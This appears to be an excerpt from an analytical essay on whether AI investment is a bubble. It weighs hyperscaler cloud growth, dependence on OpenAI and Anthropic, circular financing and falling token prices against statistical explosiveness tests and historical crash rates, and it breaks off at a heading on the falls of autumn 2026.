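Together the three took in about $110 billion, up from about $71 billion a year earlier. Growth usually slows in businesses this large, but Azure's rose from 43% in the previous quarter. 王 reports that Microsoft expects 49% to 50% in the next one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, projects that AWS will grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which would nearly double its sales.

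Customers have also signed up for much more than they now use. Microsoft's commercial backlog rose 73% in a year to $677 billion, about 2.6 years of its current cloud revenue. AWS's backlog at least doubled to $578 billion, about three years of revenue, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026). Jassy told investors that Amazon installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers are "gobbling it up", according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026).

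Some of this growth comes from ordinary companies. Amazon said that Fortune 500 companies (the largest in the US by revenue) increased their spending nearly sevenfold in a year on Bedrock, its service for using many developers' models. Companies that were already using Google's Gemini Enterprise a year ago have more than quadrupled their spending, according to Haranas. Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* that the number of customers paying by use for Microsoft's Copilot assistant grew more than 75% in one quarter. These figures are encouraging, but none includes a dollar amount, and spending can easily quadruple from a small base.

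Google's 103% growth figure also needs adjusting, because part of it came from selling complete systems built on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, for use in customers' data centres. Google books each sale once, and the buyer then has to earn the money back. Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, said growth was very strong without these sales but did not give a figure.

### Two large customers

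Ed Zitron, a technology writer and harsh critic of the industry, argues that optimists mistake a shortage of chips for broad demand. His *Don't Look Up* collects estimates by bank analysts that OpenAI and Anthropic supply 70% or more of the AI revenue of Microsoft, Google and Amazon. In the year to June 2026, OpenAI paid Microsoft $24.1 billion of its roughly $34.4 billion in AI revenue, so all other customers together paid about $10 billion.

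The two developers supply a much smaller share of total cloud revenue than of AI revenue. By the estimates Zitron quotes, AI makes up about 26% of AWS's revenue in 2026, and the two developers account for 73% of that, or about 19% of the total. The same calculation gives about 18% for OpenAI at Azure. But they account for much more of the growth, about 60% at AWS by Wells Fargo's estimate. If that was true in the third quarter, all other customers together added about 16 percentage points of AWS's 39% growth. Growth of 16% would still be healthy, but it would not require $220 billion of capital spending a year. Google is more exposed, since UBS expects the two developers to supply 48% of its cloud revenue in 2027.

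Backlog is even more concentrated. *Portents Of Doom* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) quotes an estimate from the summer that OpenAI and Anthropic owed about half of the $2.1 trillion backlog of Microsoft, Oracle, Google and Amazon, with 49% at Microsoft, 54% at Oracle, 43% at Google and 51% at Amazon. If the two companies' share at Microsoft has not changed, about $330 billion of its $677 billion backlog depends on whether these young companies can pay.

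Optimists reply that the developers buy computing to meet demand from their own customers. By Fried's account, nearly 2,000 customers pay Anthropic at least $1 million a year, and 250 pay at least $10 million. Half the Fortune 500 pay it at least $100,000 a year, and in the third quarter payments to Anthropic made up less than 0.1% of these companies' total expenses. Their spending could grow a lot if they find more uses for its models.

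Spending is concentrated among the developers' customers too. Five customers provided about 25% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Ramp, which handles payments for more than 85,000 US businesses, found that 1% of them account for 80% of the group's spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) reports that the typical firm in that top 1% spent $9,568 per employee on AI in September, about 600 times the $15.70 at the median firm. Ramp's customers include more start-ups and technology companies than the economy as a whole, so the median elsewhere is probably lower.

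The developers' customers can also leave more easily than the developers can leave their computing suppliers. Many of Anthropic's customers pay by use and have made no commitment beyond the current year, whereas Anthropic owes its suppliers minimum payments for years. Its October prospectus listed $637 billion of computing commitments. To keep computing costs at half of revenue, Anthropic would need about $1.3 trillion of revenue over the life of those contracts, or 19 years' worth at the present rate.

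### Circular financing

Circular financing makes it harder to tell who is paying, because a supplier invests in a customer that uses the money to buy from that supplier. Amazon and Google have agreed to invest up to $115 billion in the two developers in 2026, by Zitron's count, and both companies also sell them computing.

Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on computing that costs the cloud company $6 billion to provide. The cloud company reports $10 billion of revenue and $4 billion of operating profit. In cash, it has got its $10 billion back and spent $6 billion on the computing, so it has in effect exchanged $6 billion of computing for shares that it values at $10 billion. If new investors then pay twice as much per share, the cloud company can also record a $10 billion investment gain, even though no outside customer has paid anything yet.

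Suppliers in many industries lend to their customers or invest in them, which is harmless if the customers go on to earn enough to pay for what they buy. Anthropic seems to be doing so. It spent 48% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026 and 58% in the third, according to Makhana Mornings' *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (2026). Its customers' payments more than covered these costs, which were about $5.5 billion and $9.8 billion. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. Investors' money has therefore paid for very little of what Anthropic has bought so far.

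OpenAI's position looks weaker, although it is still private and publishes no full accounts. Zitron cites court testimony that OpenAI would spend around $50 billion on computing this year. Its third-quarter revenue, at an annual rate of $40 billion, does not cover that, let alone staff and other costs. Some of the computing goes on training future models, but investors still have to fund it until revenue catches up.

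Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, says investors, not customers, are funding the AI industry's profits. *Top economist warns that the AI math doesn’t make sense* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports his comparison of operating margins, which are 41% for companies that make chips and equipment and −59% for those that sell models and applications. In his view, the profitable suppliers depend on unprofitable customers that must keep growing or keep raising capital. The Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, similarly warned in June that disappointing returns could cause lenders and investors to pull back suddenly.

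Slok is right that AI's customers do not yet pay enough to cover the chips. DeLong's figures show that customer payments in the first quarter were less than a third of chip sales. But Slok overstates how much of the money for chips comes from investors in AI developers. In the third quarter, the four hyperscalers' own operations covered nearly nine tenths of their capital spending, largely with money from advertisers, shoppers and buyers of office software. That money can't run out as suddenly as venture capital, but it belongs to the hyperscalers' shareholders, who will eventually want to recover it from AI customers.

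The dependence will increase if analysts' forecasts are right. Zitron reports that they expect OpenAI and Anthropic to pay the three big cloud companies about $197 billion in 2027. If computing takes 50% to 58% of revenue, the two would need $340 to $390 billion in revenue between them, about three times their current combined run rate of roughly $118 billion. If revenue falls short, they would have to draw on their cash or raise more.

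### Investment gains in reported profits

Investments in AI developers also affect the investors' profits, because accounting rules require a company to record changes in the value of many of its shareholdings as income or loss, even if it sells nothing. DSHR's Blog cites a calculation that Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia reported $69.2 billion of non-operating gains in the first quarter of 2026, which raised the profits of the S&P 500 (an index of large US companies) by about 12%. These gains came from rising share prices rather than sales, so they don't show demand for AI.

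Gains like these can reverse. Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on its shareholdings in the third quarter of 2026, after gaining $10.7 billion a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Its net income fell 24% even though its operating income rose 30%. Amazon's net income also slipped, because the 2025 quarter had included a $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic. Microsoft reported that its net income rose 32%, or 18% excluding OpenAI.

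Operating profit excludes these gains. AWS's operating profit rose by 56% in a year and Google Cloud's tripled, so the gains can't explain the clouds' results. But most of the cost of the new equipment has not yet been deducted from those profits.

### The developers' own accounts

Anthropic's accounts are the best evidence of what customers pay for models, and the evidence on demand is mixed. Its revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. But Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that its growth from one quarter to the next fell from 144% to 47%.

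| Anthropic in 2026, billions of dollars | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Revenue added since the previous quarter | – | 6.8 | 5.4 |
| Operating profit | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Adjusted operating margin | −13% | 19% | 15% |

Percentage growth nearly always slows as a company grows, so the drop in the dollars added is more informative. Monthly figures look worse. Based on Anthropic's run rate of $65 billion at the end of July, 赵 estimates in *Anthropic业绩“好但不够好”* that revenue grew only about 3.4% to 6.6% a month in August and September. Sustained for a year, that would be growth of 50% to 115%. This is above the 29% a year that the company's listing price requires over a decade, but far below the growth many investors had assumed for the next two years.

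The slowdown has several possible explanations. Price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the two quarters, according to Nolan. That accounts for about 40% of the fall in dollars added. Summer holidays probably explain less, since SaaStr calculates that an August dip would have to be about two and a half times the size of the usual Christmas one to explain the whole shortfall. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models had a weak spell compared with rivals' and expects growth to recover in the fourth quarter. If customers had simply moved to OpenAI, though, its sales should have been unusually strong, but its run rate at the end of September was about $50 billion, when investors had expected nearly $70 billion (吕, 2026, *Anthropic营收增速下滑，AI股遭抛售*).

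Anthropic's operating loss of $567 million is less alarming than it looks. The company blamed it mainly on $5 billion of computing bought under short-term contracts, at much higher prices than it pays under long ones, and on a $2 billion charge for matching its employees' charitable donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Companies pay extra for short-term capacity when customers are waiting, so the loss is partly evidence of demand. The adjusted margin in the table excludes the donation charge and share-based pay, though share-based pay is a real cost to the other shareholders.

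Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that the company's operations generated $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of the year, after using $1.5 billion in the same period of 2025. The filing also shows that 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months, or about $2 billion, came from customers who were breaking Anthropic's rules. Fried reports that some outside experts believe many of these customers were copying Anthropic's models by training other models on their answers. If so, Anthropic would have to give up revenue to stop them from creating cheaper competitors.

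### When the price of AI falls

Developers usually charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. Both the price of a token and the number of tokens needed for a given task have been falling. SaaStr reports that one of Anthropic's new models, Claude Opus 5.5, cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with its predecessor.

Revenue is price times use, so if the price falls by a fraction p and use rises by a fraction q, revenue is multiplied by (1 − p)(1 + q). It stays the same only if q = p/(1 − p). After a 40% price cut, customers must buy 67% more to keep revenue level. After an 80% cut, they must buy five times as much.

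A hypothetical developer sells 100 million tasks a month at $10 each and pays $5 per task for computing. It introduces a model that needs 40% less computing and cuts its price by the same percentage, to $6. The table shows what happens next under different assumptions.

| Case | Tasks sold, millions | Revenue, millions of dollars | Computing, millions of dollars | Left over, millions of dollars |
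|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the price cut | 100 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Use rises 30% | 130 | 780 | 390 | 390 |
| Use rises 67% | 167 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Use doubles | 200 | 1,200 | 600 | 600 |
| Use doubles, but computing still costs $5 a task | 200 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Use doubles, but half the tasks go to a cheap rival | 100 | 600 | 300 | 300 |

A price cut that follows a cut in costs does no harm if customers respond by buying much more, but one forced by competition can remove most of the developer's margin even when use doubles. The last row shows the sceptics' main worry. If the rival charges $1 a task, a sixth of the developer's price, it takes in $100 million. Together the two sellers take in $700 million, 30% less than before, although people are using twice as much AI.

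Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are such rivals. Competition among the companies that host them pushes their price down towards the cost of computing. DSHR's Blog puts the price of a million tokens in and a million out at $5.22 for the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, $30 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and $35 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. All three were leading models in the spring. The blog also cites data from Slok on the 20 most-used models, in which Chinese models' token use rose from 80% of the American models' in May to 185% in June. At a sixth of the price, even the June volume would bring in less than a third of the American models' revenue. Such a large jump in one month suggests that the measure is volatile.

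In Ramp's data, many companies are using more AI without spending more. 赵 attributes this to open-weight models gaining market share, while Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, mainly credits falling prices for the top models. Kharazian's explanation would be better news for the leading developers, because a company that switches to a cheaper Claude model is still Anthropic's customer. Spending at the top 1% of firms in September was 3% below its July peak. If those firms had moved all their work to a model that cost 40% less per task, they must have been doing about 60% more work than in July, a big increase in two months but not quite enough to offset the lower price.

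Bedrock is a more favourable example. Its token volume rose nearly seventeenfold in a year while Fortune 500 companies' spending on it rose nearly sevenfold, so the average price of a token may have fallen by about 60%. This estimate is rough because the two figures cover different sets of customers. Customers still pay more for the best models when the work is hard. Anthropic received 60.5% of businesses' token spending on Ramp in one week of late October, despite cheap alternatives.

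Jassy expects this advantage to shrink. He told investors that six to eight models could each handle at least 95% of workloads within two to three years, and that most customers will use several of them (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). Amazon has an interest in this prediction because it earns money whichever model a customer picks. If he is right, developers will be able to charge a premium only for the remaining few per cent of workloads, and more of the gain will go to users and perhaps to cloud companies.

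Falling prices also increase how much customers must use AI to generate the required revenue. If spending stayed at its present level, that revenue would reach about $2 trillion a year, ten times today's run rate. If the industry had four years to get there and the price of a task fell by 40% each year, customers would have to buy 77 times as many tasks as they do now, roughly tripling their purchases every year. Token use on Bedrock has grown much faster than that, but from a small base, and models that work through problems at length use many tokens for each task.

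Data centre owners have some protection from falling token prices because they rent out chips by the hour. A lower token price hurts them only if it leads customers to want fewer hours. Token prices reached record lows this autumn while rents for older Nvidia chips were rising. In the table's fourth row, use doubles and the token price falls by 40%, but the developer spends 20% more on computing.

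### Storm's case against scaling

In *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, Servaas Storm (2025), an economist at Delft University of Technology, argues that the investment must fail for four reasons. First, revenue will not grow enough to repay $5 trillion of data centres, because customers will not pay much for unreliable services and the cost of running the models is outpacing revenue. Second, companies will borrow heavily to buy chips that become obsolete in two or three years. Third, suppliers of power equipment and labour cannot keep up. Fourth, "scaling", or improving models by adding data and chips, already brings diminishing returns because, he says, language models only match patterns and have no proper model of the world.

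Some of this has held up in the year since. Chinese competition pushed prices down, as he predicted, and power is scarce. Anthropic's computing costs rose by 77% in the third quarter while its revenue rose by 47%, which fits his claim about costs. But its margins had improved sharply in the second quarter, and the expensive short-term contracts explain much of the reversal. Older chips, though, have kept earning money for longer than he expected.

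Storm's central prediction about customers has done badly. Anthropic's revenue is about twelve times what it was in the quarter before he published. He also weakens his argument by accepting that specialised AI tools, including those that write code, are useful and will probably pay off, and aiming his criticism at general-purpose language models. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, runs on a general-purpose model, and the heaviest spending on such models is for writing code. SaaStr reports that business users of Claude who do not use Claude Code cost their employers under $75 a month on average, and that the top 5% of those who do use it spend roughly 20 times as much.

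The argument about diminishing returns does not settle the financial question. Each new generation of models could cost much more than the last and still repay its cost, if it takes over work that customers value highly. Models could also keep improving quickly while competition keeps prices close to cost. Storm's stronger point is that nobody has shown that customers outside programming will pay on a similar scale.

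### What users gain

Adoption outside the technology industry is still modest. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in December 2026, and the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Among businesses on Ramp, 55.9% paid for AI in September, a higher share because Ramp's customers are unusual. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 37% of the companies it surveyed saw any effect of AI on their operating profit, the same share as before.

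The 37% may be evidence, as sceptics believe, that AI is worth little to most companies, but a tool can also be useful without visibly raising profit. At the Ramp median, a company with 1,000 employees who cost it $100 million a year would spend about $188,000 a year on AI. If AI saved 1% of its employees' time, that time would be worth $1 million, more than five times the price. Yet profit would rise only if the company hired fewer people or sold more, and employees might instead finish earlier or do the work more carefully. Even if the whole $1 million were added to a yearly profit of, say, $20 million, it would be hard to notice among the usual ups and downs.

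A company where AI saves three hours of writing but adds three hours of checking would give the same survey answer. Distinguishing slow adoption from weak value would require following the same companies for several years. If adoption is merely slow, early adopters should report growing effects and keep raising their spending after their trial budgets run out. If the value is weak, their spending should level off. Either explanation could fit a survey in which the share of companies reporting an effect stays the same each year, because new adopters that have seen no effect yet may be offsetting older ones that have.

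Companies' spending is somewhat better evidence of demand than managers' statements, since customers who pay by use can stop at any time. Ramp's top 10% of firms raised their monthly spending per employee from $740 to $813 between August and September, and the median firm's spending rose too. Some earlier spending was a weaker sign of demand. SaaStr describes a spring wave of "token-maxing", in which start-ups competed to use as much AI as possible, and DSHR's Blog quotes the writer Dan Davies on large companies that now tell their staff to use tokens sensibly.

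Wider adoption at present levels of use would add little revenue. If US employers paid the Ramp median for all of the country's roughly 135 million private-sector workers, they would spend about $25 billion a year, an eighth of what the industry already takes in. For revenue to grow substantially, ordinary companies would have to use AI far more intensively, as software companies have begun to, and that usually means reorganising work around it. If the reorganisation takes five years, owners of chips already in service will fare nearly as badly as if demand were weak.

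## What counts as a bubble and what price tests can show

Weak or late demand would make AI shares a poor investment, but it would not by itself make them a bubble. Economists who study bubbles usually split a price into two parts:

P = F + B

P is the share's price, and F is its fundamental value, the cash that investors expect from the share, discounted at the cost of capital. B is the bubble, the part of the price that expected cash does not explain. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) adopts the economist Joseph Stiglitz's explanation that a bubble lasts because investors pay a high price today in the expectation of a higher one tomorrow.

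A bubble of this kind has to keep growing. Suppose a share costs $150, of which $100 is fundamental value and $50 is bubble, and investors want a return of 10% a year. The bubble part pays no dividends, so investors will hold it only if they expect it to be worth $55 in a year. If they also see a one-in-five chance that it vanishes by then, it must reach $68.75 if it survives, a gain of 37.5%. If the fundamental part grows 6% a year and the bubble survives, the share price rises 16.5% in the first year and 24.5% in the fifth. Most statistical tests for bubbles are designed to detect this accelerating growth.

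Under this definition, a high or fast-rising price is not enough to make a bubble, though people often call both bubbles. A company that earns hundreds of billions of dollars a year, as Nvidia does, can be worth trillions. Revenue growth can also justify a fast rise. Nvidia's share price went from about $18 in January 2023 to $147 in November 2024 (Sarkar and Wells, 2026, *Is There an AI Bubble?*), but its run-rate revenue from AI chips tripled in nine months of that period.

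An honest forecasting mistake is harder to classify. Suppose investors buy Anthropic shares because they expect the $895 billion of revenue that its listing price requires, but it earns only $400 billion. They lose money, but they paid for cash they expected the company to produce, and would have paid the same if they could never sell. Some economists would still call this a bubble if a sensible forecaster would have expected much less, because they measure F by what investors ought to have expected. On that wider definition, Damodaran's big market delusion is also a bubble. The narrower definition, which requires buyers to be counting on resale, separates poor forecasting from speculation.

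A later fall is not proof either, since F falls whenever investors learn something bad or want a higher return.

### Fama's joint-test problem

Eugene Fama, who shared a Nobel prize for his work on asset prices, doubts that anyone can identify a bubble in advance. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2017) quotes his definition of a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". If nobody can forecast the decline, Fama sees no reason to say that the price was wrong.

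Fama's deeper objection is that nobody can measure B directly. He told Walker in *Eugene Fama — For Whom is the Market Efficient?* that a person cannot judge whether prices reflect all available information without taking a position on what the price should be. That position is a model of risk and return. When a price and the model disagree, either the market or the model may be wrong. In *My Life in Finance*, Fama traces this "joint hypothesis problem" to a review he published in 1970.

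Whether Anthropic's listing price of $1.49 trillion looks like a bubble depends on the valuation model. An analyst who expects revenue of $600 billion in 2036, and otherwise uses Damodaran's assumptions, values the company at about $1.0 trillion and finds a bubble of $490 billion. If the analyst lowers the cost of capital from 10% to 8%, the same revenue forecast gives a value of $1.67 trillion, and the shares look cheap. The analyst cannot tell from the share price which cost of capital is right.

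The objection does not show that bubbles are absent. It applies equally to the claim that AI shares are fairly priced, because that claim needs a model too.

### How an explosiveness test works

An explosiveness test avoids estimating F. The researcher assumes that F moves roughly like a random walk, in which each change is unpredictable from the changes before it, and checks whether the price has grown in a way that a random walk rarely would. The basic test has four steps:

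1. Take the logarithm of the price, often after removing inflation. In logarithms, steady growth of 10% a year is a straight line, so only accelerating percentage growth looks explosive.
2. Fit an equation that predicts each value from the one before: x_t = μ + δx_{t−1} + u_t. Here μ is a constant and u_t is the unpredictable part. Most versions add a few recent price changes to the equation to allow for short-run momentum.
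3. Estimate δ. If δ is 0.9, the effect of an unexpected 10-point rise shrinks to 9 points in the next period and 8.1 in the one after. If δ is 1, the rise is permanent and the series is a random walk. If δ is 1.1, the effect grows to 11 and then 12.1, so the series is explosive.
4. Divide the estimate of δ − 1 by its standard error, and compare the result with a threshold. To set the threshold, simulate thousands of random walks and find the value that only 5% of them exceed.

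Phillips, Wu and Yu (2011), in *Explosive Behavior in the 1990s Nasdaq*, used this test to date exuberance as well as detect it. They ran it on an early part of the sample, then reran it as they added each later observation. An episode starts when the test statistic first rises above the threshold and ends when it falls back below. By this method, exuberance in the Nasdaq, the American share index with the most technology companies, began in mid-1995, more than a year before Alan Greenspan, then head of the Federal Reserve, spoke of "irrational exuberance" in December 1996.

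Their samples all start on the same date, so an earlier boom and bust pulls the estimate of δ down and a later boom may go undetected. In 2015, Phillips, Shi and Yu varied the start date as well. For each end date, they try every permitted start date and keep the largest statistic, then use the largest of these to test whether the series was ever explosive. With 611 months of data and a minimum window of 50 months, this takes about 158,000 regressions. Because so many regressions would produce some high statistics by chance, researchers run the same search on simulated random walks and set the threshold from the highest values they find there.

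The dates of an explosive episode depend heavily on which version of the test is used. Sarkar and Wells date the Nasdaq's episode from April 1995 to September 2000. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, applied the 2015 method to monthly prices and found a single explosive month in May 1996, followed by a main episode from November 1999 to March 2000. Both methods find explosive prices in the late 1990s, but their start dates for the main episode differ by more than four years. The difference matters to anyone who would act on the signal, because even at its lowest point after the crash, in October 2002, the Nasdaq was above its level of June 1995.

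### What the tests find in AI shares

Basele, Phillips and Shi (2025), in *Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom*, applied the 2015 method to prices of the Nasdaq and the "Magnificent Seven" stocks (Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and Tesla) from January 2017 to January 2025. For the individual stocks, they controlled for market and industry movements. They found speculative bubbles in the index and all seven stocks. From December 2022 onwards, they found bubbles in all of these except Apple.

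Sarkar and Wells studied daily prices of the same seven companies and five others in the AI supply chain (TSMC, Broadcom, ASML, Micron and Palantir). They argue that the 2011 test gives false alarms because it assumes constant volatility, meaning that the typical size of daily price moves doesn't change. AI shares go through calm and turbulent periods. A few large rises in a turbulent month can look like explosive growth when the threshold comes from random walks with constant volatility. Their own test allows volatility to change slowly over time.

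| Study and method | Period | Nasdaq | Individual companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basele and colleagues, 2015 test | 2017 to January 2025 | Explosive | 7 of 7 over the whole period; 6 of 7 from December 2022 |
| Chen and colleagues, 2015 test | 1975 to 2025 | Explosive only in 1999–2000 | 4 of 7 |
| Sarkar and Wells, 2011 test | 2022 to 2026 | – | 11 of 12 |
| Sarkar and Wells, their own test | 2020 to 2026 (companies from 2022) | Not explosive | 6 of 12 |

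The six companies that Sarkar and Wells identify are Alphabet, Nvidia, TSMC, Broadcom, Micron and Palantir. They date TSMC's episode from September 2025 and Alphabet's and Micron's from October 2025, and all three were still under way when the data ended. They date Nvidia's from November 2023 to September 2024 in one analysis and from January to August 2024 in another, so the dates are approximate.

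Differences in sample length may explain part of the disagreement over the Nasdaq. In the 2015 method, the minimum window depends on how much data there is. The usual formula gives 50 months for Chen and colleagues' sample, but about 19 months for monthly data covering the period that Basele and colleagues studied. A steep rise lasting a year and a half would nearly fill the shorter window but would be mixed with more than two years of ordinary prices in the longer one.

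Changing volatility explains some of the gap between the old and new tests, but their thresholds also differ greatly. With 1,000 trading days of data, an episode begins when the statistic passes about 0.02 under the older rule and about 0.69 under Sarkar and Wells's rule. Some stocks may have dropped off the list only because the threshold is higher. Sarkar and Wells also use a different threshold, about 3.45, to decide when an episode is over, so a stock whose statistic rises above 0.69 but stays below 3.45 for months counts as a short episode, not a lasting one.

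Estimates of how explosive the prices were weaken both studies' findings. Basele and colleagues found clearly explosive growth only for Nvidia and Tesla in 2017–2021, and coefficients very close to one elsewhere. In Sarkar and Wells's estimates for 2022–2026, only Micron's 95% confidence interval for δ lay entirely above one. For most of the other companies, the data were also consistent with a random walk.

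The Nasdaq as a whole seems not to have behaved as it did in early 2000, but some chip companies and Alphabet appear to have had episodes of unusually fast growth. The list of such companies is uncertain.

### Why an explosive price can be fair

An explosive share price doesn't prove that the share is overpriced, because fundamental value can also be explosive. For example, by the terminal-value formula given earlier, a share with a steadily growing dividend is worth F = D/(r − g), where D is next year's dividend. Suppose the dividend is $5 and the cost of capital, r, is 10%. As investors learn more about a new technology, they raise their estimate of long-run growth, g, by one percentage point at a time.

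| Expected growth | Fair price | Rise from the previous price |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $100 | – |
| 6% | $125 | 25% |
| 7% | $167 | 33% |
| 8% | $250 | 50% |

Successive pieces of equally good news raise the price by larger and larger percentages, which is the pattern an explosiveness test detects. If investors then learn that growth will be 5% after all, the price falls 60%. The price path looks like a bubble and a crash, yet every price was fair given what investors knew at the time.

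Chen and colleagues measured how often this could mislead the 2015 test by simulating share prices in a model with no bubble, in which a new technology raises dividend growth for some years before its effect fades. At a threshold meant to give false alarms 5% of the time, the test gave them in 93% of simulations when applied to prices with the long-run trend removed, and in every simulation when applied to the ratio of price to dividends. The exact rates depend on how large a boost the technology gives, but the results show that an explosive price is weak evidence of a bubble during a technological boom.

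They then tried to remove the technology's contribution from real prices. They estimated how the Nasdaq had moved with investment in information technology, productivity and patents in a period they took to be free of bubbles, used that relationship to calculate a fair price, and tested whether the gap between actual and fair prices was explosive. For the 1990s, the gap was still explosive from December 1999 to March 2000, though only at the weaker 10% significance level and not with every choice of training period. For 2020–2025 it was not explosive, and the Nasdaq was on average about 17% below their fair price.

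This is less reassuring than it sounds because IT investment includes the data-centre spending whose value is in dispute. A boom that leads companies to spend more therefore also raises the estimate of fair value. In the AI-era equation, 1% more IT investment goes with a fair Nasdaq price about 2.1% higher. If companies raised their IT investment by half, the estimated fair price would be about 2.4 times as high, whether or not customers ever paid for what was built. In the equation for the 1990s, the same increase would raise it by only about 20%.

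Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such feedback can hide a bubble. They treat an explosive gap as strong evidence of a bubble and the absence of a gap as weak evidence against one, which is the right way to read their AI result. When individual companies were tested with a similar adjustment, the signals for Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia disappeared, Tesla's remained, and a new one appeared for Apple.

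### What has followed steep rises in the past

Another approach is to ignore fundamental value and count how often earlier booms were followed by crashes. Greenwood and colleagues searched American share prices from 1926 to 2014 for industries that had at least doubled within two years, both in absolute terms and relative to the market. They also required a gain of at least 50% over five years, to exclude industries that were only recovering from a slump. They found 40 such rises, and 21 were followed by a crash, which they defined as a fall of 40% or more from a peak within the next two years.

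In the same exercise for 31 other countries, 53 of 107 rises ended in a crash. The table shows how crash frequency changes with the size of the rise.

| Rise over two years | US industries that crashed | Sectors abroad that crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Any two-year period, for comparison | 14% | 24% |
| At least 50% | 20% | 36% |
| At least 100% | 53% | 50% |
| At least 150% | 80% | 67% |

A higher chance of a crash did not mean a low average return. The 40 American industries gained 7% on average in the following year and were back where they started after two years, about the same as the market. Over those two years, the industries that crashed lost 42% and the others gained 46%. Health-care shares, for example, more than doubled between 1976 and 1978 and then rose by over 65% a year for three more years.

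Fama is therefore right that a steep rise alone does not predict poor returns, at least for rises of about 100%. At 150% and above, average returns were lower, though the evidence is statistically marginal. Bets against a booming industry are also hard to time. In the American cases that did crash, prices rose a further 30% on average after the industry first met the criteria, and peaked about six months later.

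Other information improved the forecast. Crashes were more common when volatility was rising, companies were issuing many new shares, younger companies were outperforming older ones, and most of the gain had come late in the two years. Fast sales growth, which optimists about AI often cite, is good evidence of demand, but it did not distinguish the American industries that crashed from those that did not. Anthropic's listing is an example of the share issuance that tended to precede crashes, although one company's issue is weak evidence about a whole industry.

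Four of the 40 rises were parts of the technology boom of the late 1990s, and several others belonged to the boom of 1929, so the number of independent episodes is well below 40. A crash also does not show that the earlier price was too high, as the example of the $5 dividend shows. The counts are most useful as a starting estimate of risk. For AI shares that have doubled relative to the market in two years, that estimate is about a 50% chance of a 40% fall from a peak in the next two years, which an investor can then adjust for what is different this time.

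### Models that predict a date

Log-periodic models go further and estimate when a boom will end. They describe the logarithm of the price with one equation:

log price = A + τ^m × [B + C cos(ω log τ − φ)]

τ is the time left until the critical time, when a change of direction is most likely, and A is the log price at that moment. B here is a negative number that sets the size of the rise, not the bubble component. The exponent m, between 0 and 1, makes growth accelerate as τ shrinks. The cosine term adds swings that come closer and closer together, which supporters attribute to traders copying one another.

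If m is 0.5, B is −0.1 and time is in months, the model without its swings has the price rising 35% between 36 and nine months before the critical time, 22% in the next eight months and 11% in the last month. The model's users claim only that a crash becomes more likely at the critical time, not that one must happen.

The equation has seven adjustable numbers, including the critical time, so it can fit many price histories, even some that did not end in a crash. Wang and Chen report that calibration has historically been difficult, that results change with the period chosen, and that poorly constrained versions give false positives. Newer versions also use measures of hype taken from text, which adds a risk of fitting the past too closely. A good fit made after a crash does not show that the model would have given a useful warning, so these models deserve little weight in predicting when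 the AI boom will end.

### Judging each layer separately

No single test can settle whether there is a bubble, so Wang and Chen propose combining five kinds of evidence: how exposed a company is to AI, estimates of its fundamental value, the behaviour of its share price, hype and share issuance, and whether capital spending can pay for itself. They apply this approach to each layer of the industry because the layers have different economics.

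| Layer | What supports prices | What could inflate them |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Large sales, high margins, scarce supply | Investors treat a shortage as permanent; customers order twice |
| Cloud platforms | Established customers and strong finances | Companies spend to defend their position and earn low returns |
| Data centres and power | Scarce capacity | Overbuilding; loans that outlast the equipment |
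| Model developers | Fast adoption | High computing costs, cheap rivals, undisclosed terms |
| Applications | Tools built into customers' work | Thin products that customers can easily replace |

Writing in May 2026, they concluded that AI was a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They saw signs of a bubble in highly valued private model developers, application companies with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects. They thought revenue already earned gave substantial support to the valuations of the largest listed suppliers of AI infrastructure.

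Looking at each layer is clearly better than asking whether "AI" is a bubble, because evidence about Nvidia's profits is little help in judging an unprofitable start-up. But the verdict rests on judgement, since Wang and Chen make no new estimates and set no numerical limits for moving a layer from "boom" to "bubble risk". The claim that some part of a booming industry is overpriced is also nearly always safe, since it would be surprising if every company were priced correctly.

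Their ranking also conflicts with the explosiveness tests. Sarkar and Wells found most of their explosive prices among chip companies, the layer that Wang and Chen consider best supported. Both findings could be right, because chip companies' profits grew explosively too. The layers that worried Wang and Chen most consisted largely of private companies, whose shares had no daily price to test. Anthropic has since listed, but too recently to provide enough price data for a test.

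### The falls of autumn 2026

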